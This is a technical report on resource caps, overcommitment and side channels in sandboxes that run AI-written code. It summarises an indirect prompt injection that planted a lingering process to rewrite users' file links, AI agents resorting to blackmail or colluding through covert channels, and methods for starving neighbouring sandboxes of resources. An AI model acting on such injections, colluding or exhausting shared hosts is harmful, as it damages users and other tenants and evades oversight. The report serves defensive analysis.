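# Resource exhaustion and side channels in sandboxes that run AI-written code

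## What is a code-execution service, and what do its basic limits do?

A code-execution service runs submitted programs and returns their results. In the services discussed here, an AI model writes the programs, usually because a person has asked for something the model does poorly in plain text, such as an exact calculation or an analysis of a large spreadsheet. Often nobody reads the program before it runs, so the service runs it in a sandbox, a confined environment on a physical machine called the host. One host often runs many sandboxes, which may belong to different tenants, the customers or users whose work and data the service must keep apart.

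Part of that job is to stop a program from reaching anything outside its sandbox. Another part is to stop it from using up resources that other sandboxes need. Operators do this with resource caps, which are enforced limits on resources such as memory, processor time and the number of processes. Caps work well against a program that loops forever or fills memory. They do not hide a program's activity from other sandboxes on the same hardware, and they cover some shared resources much better than others.

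### The path of one request

A user might upload a file of sales records and ask which products sell best. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that the model using its code-execution tool first judges whether running code would help. If so, the model writes a program or shell command and sends it as a structured request. Anthropic's servers, not the model, then run the command in a sandbox and add the output to the conversation.

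The control plane is the part of the service between the model and the sandbox. It checks who is asking, picks a host and finds or starts a sandbox there. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the control plane of Amazon's Lambda in detail. Lambda is a general service that runs customers' short programs, called functions. Its design isn't specific to AI, but a request follows much the same path. A front end authenticates the request and loads the function's settings. The Worker Manager then looks for a sandbox that already holds the function. If none is free, a Placement service chooses a host with room, typically in under 20 milliseconds, and requests a new sandbox there. A manager process on the host passes the input into the sandbox, collects the response or error and returns it to the front end. Each host runs hundreds or thousands of these sandboxes.

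Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, worked out how code is handled inside ChatGPT's sandbox, partly by asking the model to list the sandbox's files and processes. His *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* describes a small web application inside the sandbox that receives code and files from OpenAI's server and passes the code to a Jupyter kernel, a Python process that keeps variables alive between runs (unrelated to the operating-system kernels discussed below). Park inferred this from outside OpenAI, using tests in 2024, and OpenAI may have changed the layout since.

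A model may run code many times to answer a single question. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, if a program fails, the model can rewrite and rerun it until it works, using the same sandbox and files. Users can download the files the model creates until the sandbox expires, which happens after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then discards the sandbox's data. In its hosted sandboxes for agents, OpenAI copies finished output files to storage that outlasts the sandbox. Network access is usually restricted or disabled. Anthropic's sandbox has no internet connection, and OpenAI's *Containers* reference lists a policy that either disables outbound traffic or limits it to named domains.

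### Which kernel handles the program's requests?

A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, send data or start another process. It requests each of these actions through a system call. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a bug in how it handles a system call can give the program the same control. The three common classes of sandbox engine differ in which kernel receives the calls.

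Code in a container runs on the host's own kernel. Linux gives the container a separate view of processes and network interfaces, limits its resources and can block chosen system calls. Blocking more calls is safer but breaks more programs, and Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different calls to run without problems. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products for AI-written code. In Daytona, the only container product among them, the kernel version visible inside the sandbox matched the host's. A published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore applies inside the sandbox too, until the host is patched.

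A userspace kernel is a program that sits between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. The best-known example is gVisor. Its central component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the host and implements system calls itself. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, no call passes straight through to the host. When the Sentry needs the host, it makes its own calls from a small permitted set, and a slightly more privileged helper process manages the container's files. The gVisor project compares this to a virtual machine because the sandboxed program has its own inner kernel.

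A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly and use little memory, so that a service can give each program its own. It has its own Linux kernel, which the service treats as untrusted. The processor's virtualisation hardware and a small monitor program on the host, such as Amazon's Firecracker, confine that kernel and provide it with a virtual disk and network card. Agache and colleagues report that each microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead and starts in under 125 milliseconds. Ordinary virtual machines typically take seconds to start.

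Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the different system calls that each engine made to the host while the sandbox ran a small data-analysis program. The container engine made 62, gVisor 41, and the three microVM engines 25, 13 and 8. These counts follow the order of the classes, but they are not a safety ranking. The study also checked how many of 14 kernel features used in past exploits a program in the sandbox could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B (a microVM product based on Firecracker), 11 in Daytona and 12 in Arrakis (also a microVM product). A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, but the difference between the microVM products suggests that configuration matters a good deal, as well as class.

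Some services instead use language-level isolates, where a language runtime such as the V8 JavaScript engine keeps several programs apart inside one process. Agache and colleagues ruled this out for Lambda because customers must be able to run arbitrary Linux programs. They also note that using isolates means trading off some resistance to timing attacks.

Vendors' terms don't reliably show what kind of sandbox a service uses. For example, OpenAI calls its Code Interpreter sandbox a container but defines that as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". In this report, a container always means a sandbox that uses the host's kernel.

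### How a control group counts, and what happens at each cap

Control groups matter for other sandboxes as well as containers, because the host has to share out its processors and memory whichever kernel handles a program's system calls. gVisor relies on the host's control groups to defend against resource exhaustion. Firecracker has its own rate limits for disk and network, but leaves the host's Linux kernel to manage competition for processor time and memory.

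*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the Linux kernel's reference for control groups, describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in the group of the process that created it, so a program cannot escape its limits by launching copies of itself. When a program first uses a piece of memory, the kernel counts it toward the total for the program's group until the kernel frees that memory. Each group's total includes the usage of every group below it in the tree, so a limit on one group also restricts the groups below it.

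Suppose a tenant's group has a memory limit of 3 GB and contains two sandboxes with limits of 2 GB each. Linux allows the sandboxes' limits to add up to more than the group's limit. This is called overcommitment, and services do it deliberately. If both sandboxes grow to 1.5 GB, neither has reached its own limit, but the group has. The kernel first tries to recover memory, for example by dropping cached file data. If that fails, it kills a process in the group, possibly in a sandbox whose program was working normally. It doesn't kill processes outside the group.

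| Cap | What it counts | What happens when a program reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor quota | Processor time used in each short period | The kernel pauses the group until the next period |
| Memory limit | Program memory, cached file data, some kernel data and network buffers | The kernel tries to recover memory, then kills a process in the group |
| Process limit | Processes and threads | Attempts to start another one fail, while existing ones continue |
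| I/O limit | Bytes or operations per second on a device | The kernel delays further reads or writes |
| Disk-space limit | Space used in the sandbox's storage | Further writes fail |
| Wall-clock timeout | Time elapsed since the run began | The service stops the run and returns an error |

The processor quota slows a program without ending it. With a quota of 50 milliseconds in every 100, a program with one busy thread runs about half the time. A program with four busy threads on four cores uses up the same allowance in 12.5 milliseconds and is then paused for the remaining 87.5. The quota measures time on the processor, and Heo notes that it does not account for how fast the processor is running. It also does not measure how heavily a program uses parts that the cores share.

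Operators can also set a softer memory limit. Above it, the kernel slows the group and tries to reclaim its memory, but never kills its processes. At the hard limit, the kernel may kill one process and leave the rest of the program running, unless the operator has configured it to kill the whole group together. Heo describes the memory accounting as "not completely water-tight", though good enough to control total consumption "to a reasonable extent". When processes in different groups use the same memory, it is not predictable which group's usage will include it.

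The process limit guards against fork bombs, which are programs that endlessly copy themselves. Each copy takes memory, but a fork bomb is likely to exhaust the supply of process numbers before it reaches a memory limit.

I/O limits restrict how fast a program can read and write, so a program that writes slowly can still fill a disk. Preventing that requires a separate limit on disk space, such as a virtual disk of fixed size. In September 2025 Anthropic listed 1 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space for its Python sandbox. OpenAI's default is 1 GB of memory, and customers can pay for up to 64 GB.

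None of the control-group limits covers elapsed time. A program that sleeps uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory, so the service has to time each run from outside the sandbox. Anthropic's tool returns a specific error when a run exceeds its maximum time, and Lambda's limit in early 2019 was 15 minutes. But a timeout on one run does not necessarily limit everything that happens in the sandbox. Park showed that a program in ChatGPT's sandbox could leave a process working in the background until the user's session ended, which could be hours later. He recommends restricting such processes and capping memory, processor use and execution time. On Linux, an operator can kill an entire control group at once, even while its processes are creating new ones.

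In a microVM, some of these caps apply inside the guest. The operator sets the virtual machine's memory and number of cores, and the guest kernel divides them among its programs. Each microVM runs as one Firecracker process on the host, so a limit on host processes does not apply to the programs inside the guest.

Someone has to turn these limits on and set them. Linux enables no controller by default, and a group's memory, processor and process limits start at "max", which means no limit.

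### Escape, and harm without escape

An escape happens when code in a sandbox accesses or runs something outside it, for example by exploiting a kernel bug to read the host's files. The engine classes described above exist mainly to prevent this. Three other harms can occur without an escape.

One risk is denial of service, in which a sandbox uses so much of a finite resource that other work slows, fails or crashes. Operators call the mild form the noisy-neighbour effect. Caps on resource use are the main defence.

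Data can also leak through a side channel, an unintended effect that lets an attacker infer a victim's data without the victim's help. For example, someone in a block of flats who hears water running in the pipes at six every morning can infer when their neighbour gets up. In a computer, the side channel is usually timing. One program's activity changes how quickly another program's operations finish, so an attacker can time their own program's operations to infer what the victim's program is doing.

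The same pipes can serve as a covert channel, an unintended path that two cooperating parties use to communicate when a rule forbids it. For example, two residents who aren't allowed to speak to each other could agree that one knock on the pipe means yes and two mean no. Unlike the victim of a side channel, who is unaware of it, the sender in a covert channel wants the message to arrive.

Agache and colleagues list protection against information disclosure and covert channels among Lambda's requirements, along with protection against programs gaining extra privileges. A sandbox that is hard to escape can still leak information. According to the gVisor project, any code running on a machine may be able to exploit a hardware side channel, whether it runs natively, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine, and gVisor generally does not protect against this.

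### Where harmful code comes from

The most common source of harmful code is probably a mistake by the model. It may write a loop that never ends, or load a file far larger than the sandbox's memory and then try again when the run fails. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Security* that unclear requests and long conversations can also push a model towards dangerous actions when no attacker is involved. Mistakes can easily exhaust a resource, but they are very unlikely to extract a neighbour's secret, because that takes deliberate and repeated measurement.

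Harmful instructions can also arrive in the data the model processes. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a document or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Chhabra and colleagues cite work on eight defences against this, in which attacks adapted to the defences succeeded half the time. In Park's demonstration, the injected instructions started a background program that replaced the links in a user's Word and Excel files with the attacker's own. The program could do this without leaving the sandbox because the user's files were already there. Such an attacker needs no account with the service, so an honest customer's sandbox may be running hostile code.

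A malicious customer has more options. They can ask the model for a particular program, or upload one directly on a general service like Lambda, and repeat the attempt as often as the account allows. Repeated attempts are useful for side-channel attacks, because the attacker must first get a sandbox onto the right host and may then need many measurements.

Finally, an agent may pursue its assigned task by means that nobody authorised. Chhabra and colleagues mention that Anthropic researchers observed models with a goal and some autonomy resorting to blackmail or corporate espionage to achieve it. Those cases did not involve attacks on neighbouring sandboxes, so they support the general possibility but are little help in estimating how likely such attacks are. The possibility matters most for covert channels, which need a cooperating program at both ends. Two agents working on related tasks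 could supply those programs without any human attacker.

### One tenant on its own machines, or many on shared ones

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume a single tenant, an operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure it trusts. They explicitly exclude isolation between tenants and side channels in the processor. The main danger for that operator is code escaping to the host. If one sandbox slows another, the operator loses some of its own time and can kill the sandbox responsible. Outsiders can't rent a sandbox on the same machine, but side and covert channels still matter because injected code in one sandbox could try to steal secrets from another, or two agents told to work independently could secretly communicate.

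On a shared service, a stranger can slow another customer's work or infer their data. The attacker may need only an ordinary account and some luck with co-location, which means landing on the same host as the victim. Lambda's first design kept customers in separate virtual machines and used containers only to separate functions belonging to the same customer. Its designers gave this up partly because it was hard to pack work efficiently into virtual machines of fixed size.

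Providers save money by packing many sandboxes onto each server. Agache and colleagues put memory at roughly 40% of the capital cost of a typical server. An idle sandbox holds its memory but needs almost no processor time, so the provider can sell that time to another customer. They call this "fundamentally a statistical bet" that the sandboxes will not all become busy at once. The bet gets safer as a host runs more workloads, but only if those workloads are unrelated, since programs from one customer, or to some extent one industry, tend to be busy together. The cheapest arrangement is therefore to put unrelated customers on the same host, which is also where side channels do the most damage.

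## How much does AI-written code demand, and how tight can the caps be?

Many sandboxes can share a host only if their programs use few resources most of the time, as coding agents do. A coding agent is a model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Its sandbox is nearly idle for most of a task, but a test run or a package installation needs many times as much memory for a second or two. A memory cap near the usual level therefore kills legitimate work, while a cap near the peak reserves memory that mostly goes unused. Some large operators set generous caps and overcommit their hosts, which saves money but lets sandboxes interfere with each other.

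### What coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the agent program Claude Code on software engineering tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark and recorded each container's processor and memory use once a second. The model GLM-4.7-Flash attempted all 111 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 33 of them, for a total of 144 runs. There were no caps, so the figures show the programs' full demand.

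The agent program itself needed about 185 MB of memory. Almost all memory use above that came from tool calls, the commands the agent runs in its sandbox. Tests and installations temporarily raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time, but 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB happened during them. The link was weaker with GLM, where tool calls took up 35.8% of the time and 67.3% of the bursts happened during them.

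Processor use averaged only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so memory runs out first. If the 128 GB test machine reserved 2 to 4 GB for each sandbox, its memory would be full at 32 to 64 sandboxes, with almost two-thirds of its processor capacity idle.

The study's best-known figure is a memory peak 15.4 times the average. It comes from the most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, where memory averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. Zheng and colleagues compare this ratio with about 1.5 for short cloud functions and 2 to 3 for microservices, the small long-running programs that make up many websites. This exaggerates the difference because it compares their worst case with typical values for the others.

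They also report that 55–60% of task time passed outside the model, with start-up taking 31–48% of the total and tool calls 13–24%. Most of the start-up time went on preparing the files of very large container images, and a service that keeps sandboxes ready could avoid much of it.

Other measurements support the general pattern. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool calls took between 13% and 48% of the total time in tests of three agent programs. It also reports eight hours of records from 100 agent sandboxes on a commercial platform, which were mostly idle, with short bursts of activity. The records contain only one sample a minute, so they probably miss many bursts as brief as the ones Zheng and colleagues saw.

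### Why one fixed cap fits badly

A memory cap of 4,060 MB would let the medical imaging task finish, but on average the task would use only 6.5% of the memory the host reserved. A cap of 500 MB is almost twice the task's average use, but the first large test run would need far more memory than the kernel could recover, so the kernel would kill a process.

A separate cap for each task would solve this if the operator could predict the peak. Peaks ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB, and Zheng and colleagues found nothing in the model's behaviour that predicted them. Peak memory depended on what the commands did and had little correlation with the number of exchanges with the model or the amount of text it wrote. An earlier run of the same task may not predict the peak either. In three runs of one task, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. This is only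 one task, and the figures are for running time rather than memory, so they are weak evidence of how much memory use varies between runs.

Memory can also build up within a run. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. In the worst case, these retries left 502 MB unreleased, so a cap based on the first attempt may be too low for later ones.

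A kill was particularly disruptive in this set-up because the agent program ran inside the container, so the agent lost its record of the work so far. A new run might take a different approach and fail. A service that keeps the conversation on its own servers would lose less.

Zheng and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own control group and slowing or freezing low-priority groups when memory runs short, instead of killing them. They tested this by replaying three recorded runs that together needed about 1,233 MB, with a combined limit of 1,100 MB. All three runs finished with the controller, but the kernel killed one without it. The controller relies on changes to the Linux kernel that were still under review, and the test was much smaller than the load on a commercial host, which runs hundreds of sandboxes.

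### What tight caps did to a benchmark

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands, and its developers recommend an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. When engineers at Anthropic ran it, their scores didn't match the official leaderboard's, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. They traced the mismatch to how the two systems enforced the recommendations. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container the recommended amount and killed it as soon as it went over. The leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the amount briefly.

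Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six set-ups, ranging from this strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement, which is more than the gap between many leading models on the leaderboard.

The infrastructure failures were mainly out-of-memory kills, often after a momentary spike. They affected 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement, 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and 0.5% without a cap. Raising the cap to three times the recommended amount changed success rates no more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then raised the success rate by almost 4 points but reduced infrastructure errors by only 1.6 points,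 so preventing crashes did not explain most of the gain.

The rest of the improvement came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models started by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight cap, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the model had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the calculation from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight cap therefore favours some approaches to the same task over others.

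Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. The effect also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving containers five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each sandbox one amount of memory and setting the kill limit higher, at about three times the recommended amount for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The right multiple for another service depends on how generous its guarantee is. On a shared host, the operator must then either keep the extra memory free for every sandbox, which wastes most of it, or promise the same spare memory to several sandboxes at once.

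### Why operators overcommit

As with Lambda, the reason is cost. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sandboxes that each need one processor core every other second. Giving each its own core leaves both cores idle half the time, but if their busy seconds alternate, the sandboxes can share one core at half the price.

This saving matters more as models get cheaper. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models at their highest effort setting on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark. Sandbox processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. They also found that, among models that score at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the cheapest released in November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), while the cheapest released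 in July 2026 costs about $0.11. The price of renting processors and memory has hardly changed.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, overcommits memory and cores on the system it uses to train and test agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one unit of about 160 hosts, with 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory, that holds around 380,000 sandboxes at peak. That is about 13 sandboxes per core, with roughly 660 MB of memory each. A sample request in the report sets limits of 4 cores and 4 GB. If every sandbox had those limits, they would add up to about six times the unit's memory and fifty times its cores. Many sandboxes probably have lower limits, so the true ratios may be lower.

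DeepSeek runs these sandboxes for its own training, so it bears the loss if they slow each other down. Commercial providers overcommit too. According to Li and colleagues, E2B gives a sandbox physical memory only when its program first uses it. Modal guarantees each sandbox a minimum processor capacity and lets it use more when the host has spare capacity.

Memory is harder to share than processor time, because an idle sandbox still holds it. The host can move the sandbox's data to disk while the agent waits for the model, but it has to load the data back before the next tool call, which takes time. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports a test in which the submitted jobs' combined peak memory needs reached up to 8.6 times the host's memory. Starting every job immediately led to long delays, out-of-memory kills and timeouts.

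### How a crowded host distorts results

Overcommitment can also spoil an agent's work without crashing anything. If an agent trying to speed up a program times two versions of it, and a neighbouring sandbox is busy during the second test, the agent may discard the faster version.

Li and colleagues define tool-call fidelity as how well a sandbox preserves the results and running times a tool call would have with its full resources. To measure it, they ran each call five times on a host that reserved everything the sandboxes had asked for. They counted a call on a shared host as faithful if it took less than 10% longer than the slowest of those five runs. They left out calls shorter than a second.

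The TideSand system tries to overcommit without losing fidelity. When the model's reply contains a demanding command, TideSand holds back the reply until the host has room to run the command. To the agent, the delay looks the same as a slow model. If memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and restores it before their next command. It can also stop a call that overloads the host, return the sandbox to its earlier state and run the call again later.

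To compare policies fairly, Li and colleagues recorded agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three benchmarks and replayed the recordings on a 64-core machine. The commands ran for real, but the models' replies came from the recordings. On a set of scientific tasks, strict reservation used 23% of the processor capacity on average and never more than a fifth of the memory. A simple policy that admitted new sandboxes whenever use was below 80% kept the processors fully busy for an hour, and many calls slowed down during that time.

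TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar fidelity. Its fidelity was 7–44% higher than that of the other overcommitment policies, at about the same throughput. One of those policies, a version of Zheng and colleagues' controller, achieved fidelity of 52–84%. It could not create a separate control group for each tool call, so this result doesn't fully test the original design.

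Li and colleagues also measured the effect on scores in AlgoTune, a benchmark that measures how much faster an agent can make numerical programs run. They scored the same finished programs under each policy. Simple overcommitment changed the score by 77% on average, compared with 4% for TideSand and 1% for a second run under strict reservation. The standard deviation across the 32 tasks was 278%, so a few tasks may account for much of the 77% average. Overcommitment should affect scores much less on a benchmark that only checks for the right answer.

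The test may understate the damage because it replays recordings, whereas a live agent that received a misleading timing might choose a different next step. TideSand also predicts a call's needs from the same sandbox's last three demanding calls. That is reasonable for ordinary work, but Li and colleagues did not test it against a tenant trying to overload the host.

### Programs that exhaust resources on request

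*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested whether models would write and run such programs when asked. Its benchmark, CIRCLE, has 1,260 prompts for programs that put heavy demands on the processor, memory or disk. Sixty are direct, such as a request to repeat a pointless conversion of random data until a set time is up. The other 1,200 are indirect and combine each of 60 tasks with 20 innocent-sounding introductions, such as a claim that the user is calibrating a system that adds servers when demand rises.

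Chua gave the prompts to seven Google and OpenAI models that could run code on their makers' services. Another copy of GPT-4.1, which was one of the models tested, classified each outcome. In the table, "other" covers replies in which the model suggested something safer, asked a question, or wrote code that was faulty or too simple for the task.

| Model | Refused | Ran successfully | Timed out | Other |
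|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

Refusals were rare, but the programs didn't necessarily do any harm. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of such services, including 1 to 2 GB of memory. A program that "ran successfully" used a lot of resources and finished within its caps. One prompt asked for the largest array that would fit comfortably in about 2 GB, which an engineer might reasonably want to know, so refusing it wouldn't obviously be right.

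The timeouts partly reflect the services' own limits. Google documented a limit of 30 seconds per run, which probably explains why Gemini models timed out so often. In those cases, the model complied with the request and the cap then stopped the run.

Chua's figures don't clearly support his conclusion that indirect wording substantially weakens the models' defences. In his main comparison, direct prompts ran successfully more often than indirect ones (25.0% against 16.0%) and timed out less often (6.7% against 29.3%). Those rates come from Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, and neither measures refusal.

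Newer models have replaced all seven, and there appears to be no published repeat of CIRCLE on models from 2026. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, including CIRCLE, but reruns none of them. Young and Moody point out that none of the thirteen comes with a standard measure of how well judges agree on what counts as a refusal. It is therefore unknown how often current models refuse such requests, though they may well refuse more of them than the older models did.

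### Why a refusal cannot replace a cap

Even a model that refused every harmful request would still exhaust resources by accident. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary tasks and had a language model check the logs for excessive use of resources. On tasks that involved writing code, it flagged none of the runs by Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 35% of the runs by an agent program called Agno with GPT-5. In two other agent programs, the rates for GPT-5 were 1% and 5%, so the software around the model made a large difference. The definition of excessive use is broad and includes repeating a failed command without making progress, which wastes time but rarely threatens a host. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on one of DeepSeek's models, also describes agents in training that frequently crashed their environment by accident, but it gives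 no frequency.

A model also can't reliably predict how many resources a program will use. A few lines of code that safely load a small file will run out of memory on a very large one. A test command may start hundreds of programs that the model has never read. Even the length and course of an agent's work do not predict its peak memory, so a model is unlikely to predict it from the request alone.

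Some code runs without the model checking it, such as a program the user uploads or code that a package runs during installation. Anyone who wants to exhaust a resource can also reword a refused request and try again. If a model refused 99% of such requests and each attempt were independent, a hundred attempts would produce about one success on average.

A cap applies to what a program uses, regardless of who wrote it or why. Refusals are still useful because they keep the service from starting some programs that the cap would have to stop. But each cap limits only one sandbox, and on an overcommitted host the caps add up to more than the machine can provide.

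## How can a capped sandbox still slow or crash its neighbours?

The simplest way for a sandbox to harm its neighbours while staying within its caps is to use its full allowance on an overcommitted host, where the allowances add up to more than the machine has. A provider could prevent this by reserving every sandbox's full allowance, but that is expensive and would leave other gaps. The kernel does some work for a sandbox without counting it towards the sandbox's caps. Sandboxes on the same kernel share internal tables of limited size, and very few of these have a per-sandbox cap. MicroVMs and userspace kernels hand some operations to host programs that the sandbox's caps don't fully cover. Control groups don't measure traffic between the processor and memory. Sandbox caps also don't include all the resources the service uses to start sandboxes, store their files and collect their output.

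Most of the evidence comes from laboratory machines and from cloud servers that researchers rented for themselves. The production incidents happened on DeepSeek's training platform, where agents caused them and no hostile customer was involved.

### The caps add up to more than the host has

A host with 64 GiB of memory might run 64 sandboxes, each capped at 4 GiB. The caps add up to 256 GiB, four times what the host has. If each sandbox normally uses 0.5 GiB, together they use 32 GiB, which leaves 32 GiB free, ignoring what the host needs for itself. A sandbox that bursts up to its cap needs another 3.5 GiB. Nine simultaneous bursts bring the total to 63.5 GiB, which still fits, but a tenth brings it to 67 GiB, more than the host has.

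Suppose that each sandbox bursts 5% of the time and that the bursts are independent. On average, 3.2 sandboxes are bursting at any moment. The chance that exactly k are bursting is C(64, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁶⁴⁻ᵏ, where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k sandboxes out of 64. Summing from k = 10 to 64 gives about 0.12%, so the host would be short of memory for a little under two minutes a day in total. In a fleet of 1,000 such hosts, about one would be short at any moment.

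That may be an acceptable risk, but it depends almost entirely on the bursts being independent. A tenant with ten sandboxes on the host can exhaust the host's memory at will by making them all burst together, without any of them exceeding its cap. A tenant with only five needs five of the other 59 sandboxes to be bursting at the same moment, which happens about 17% of the time, so it could keep trying until it succeeds.

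Sandboxes running harmless code may also have bursts of demand at the same time. Huang and colleagues report that a single training or evaluation job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once, all of which must prepare their files and tools at about the same time. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent's memory use peaked, on average, about 65% of the way through its task. Because tasks vary in length, sandboxes that start together won't all peak at exactly the same time, but their bursts are unlikely to be fully independent.

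MicroVMs add a further problem because the guest kernel keeps memory that a program has freed for later use, and doesn't return it to the host unless the operator has configured it to. In the example, ten microVMs could then exhaust the host even if they burst at different times, because each would still hold its 4 GiB. On DeepSeek's platform, the median microVM sandbox lasted 15.5 minutes and one in a hundred lasted more than three hours, so this memory has plenty of time to build up.

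When the host runs short of memory, the kernel responds much as it does when a group reaches its limit. It tries to recover memory, which slows down programs that need the data again, and then kills a process. Because no sandbox has reached its own limit, that process can belong to any tenant. A microVM runs as a single process on the host, so if the kernel kills it, the tenant may lose everything in the sandbox's memory. Host memory shortages can affect every class of sandbox engine.

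A monitoring program that waits for signs of memory pressure before deciding what to stop may act too late. Zheng and colleagues recorded changes in memory use of up to 2.9 GB within one second.

Processor time is easier to overcommit than memory, because the kernel can make every program wait a little longer instead of killing one. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one host. Each host checks its own capacity and rejects new sandboxes when it is too full. This is good evidence that heavy overcommitment can work for an operator's own jobs, but little evidence that it works when a tenant deliberately tries to exhaust the host's capacity.

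### The kernel does work that it doesn't charge to the sandbox

The kernel does some work in its own background threads, which belong to the top-level group rather than to any sandbox's group. If one of these threads starts a new process, that process also belongs to the top-level group. A program can therefore cause work that its own limits don't cover.

In *Houdini's Escape*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019) looked for ordinary actions inside a container that have this effect. They tested five groups of actions in Docker, a widely used container system, on a laboratory machine and on an Amazon server rented for their sole use. The containers had resource limits and no special privileges on the host.

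The largest effect came from how the host handled crashes. When a program crashes, Linux can start a crash reporter on the host to record what went wrong. The reporter uses far more processor time than the crash itself, and the kernel counts none of that time toward the container's usage. On the laboratory machine, a container that used 7.4% of one core kept all 12 logical cores busy. On the Amazon server, a container that used 22.5% of one core occupied all 36.

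Tighter caps reduced total processor use, but the host still used far more than the container's own figures showed. With the container held to a small fraction of one core, the host used about 207 times as much processor time as those figures showed on the laboratory machine and about 192 times as much on the Amazon server. When Gao and colleagues also limited the container to 50 processes, which could be too few for many legitimate programs, the ratios were still 98 and 144. Memory was undercounted too. The host's memory use rose by about 1 GB, while Docker recorded less than 16 MB for the container.

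A neighbouring container slowed sharply even when the attacker's container was confined to a different core. Its score on a processor benchmark fell by 94% on the laboratory machine, from 632.5 to 35.2 operations per second, and by 82% on the Amazon server. Separate cores did not help because the crash reporters ran on all of them.

A capped sandbox can also slow its neighbours' disk writes. To save time, Linux first collects written data in memory and copies it to disk later. A program can ask the kernel to copy all of this data immediately, including data written by other containers on the host, whose disk operations may then have to wait. In Gao and colleagues' tests, such requests cut a neighbour's speed at writing one large file to 2% of normal on the laboratory machine and 13% on the Amazon server. Docker's statistics showed no disk activity for the attacker, so a limit on its disk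 use would not have prevented the slowdown.

An attacker can also benefit from slowing a neighbour. Gao and colleagues put two containers on the same core, where they competed for processor time. When the attacker slowed the victim's disk, the victim spent more time waiting and left the core free. On the laboratory machine, the attacker's program then ran almost as fast as it did alone. A customer might therefore slow a neighbour to get more work done for the same price. Cooperating containers can also use these delays to pass messages.

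Other actions had smaller effects. A container that made the host's logging service record events could add 5% to 20% to the host's processor use and about 2 MB of disk traffic per second. All of these tests used containers that shared the host's kernel, and they caused slowdowns but no host crashes. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles crashes, so any crash reporter it starts runs inside the sandbox and counts towards the sandbox's limits.

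The tests used Docker from 2018 and kernels 4.15 and 4.20, and Linux has improved since then. Version 2 of control groups, which Heo's reference describes, can charge delayed disk writes to the group that produced them if the operator has turned on both the memory and I/O controllers and the host's filesystem supports it. DeepSeek's platform and Zheng and colleagues' test machine both use version 2. Even with version 2, a request to write out everything still covers the whole host. Operators can also disable the host's crash reporter, but they lose information that helps them diagnose faults.

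### Neighbours share kernel tables that have no cap

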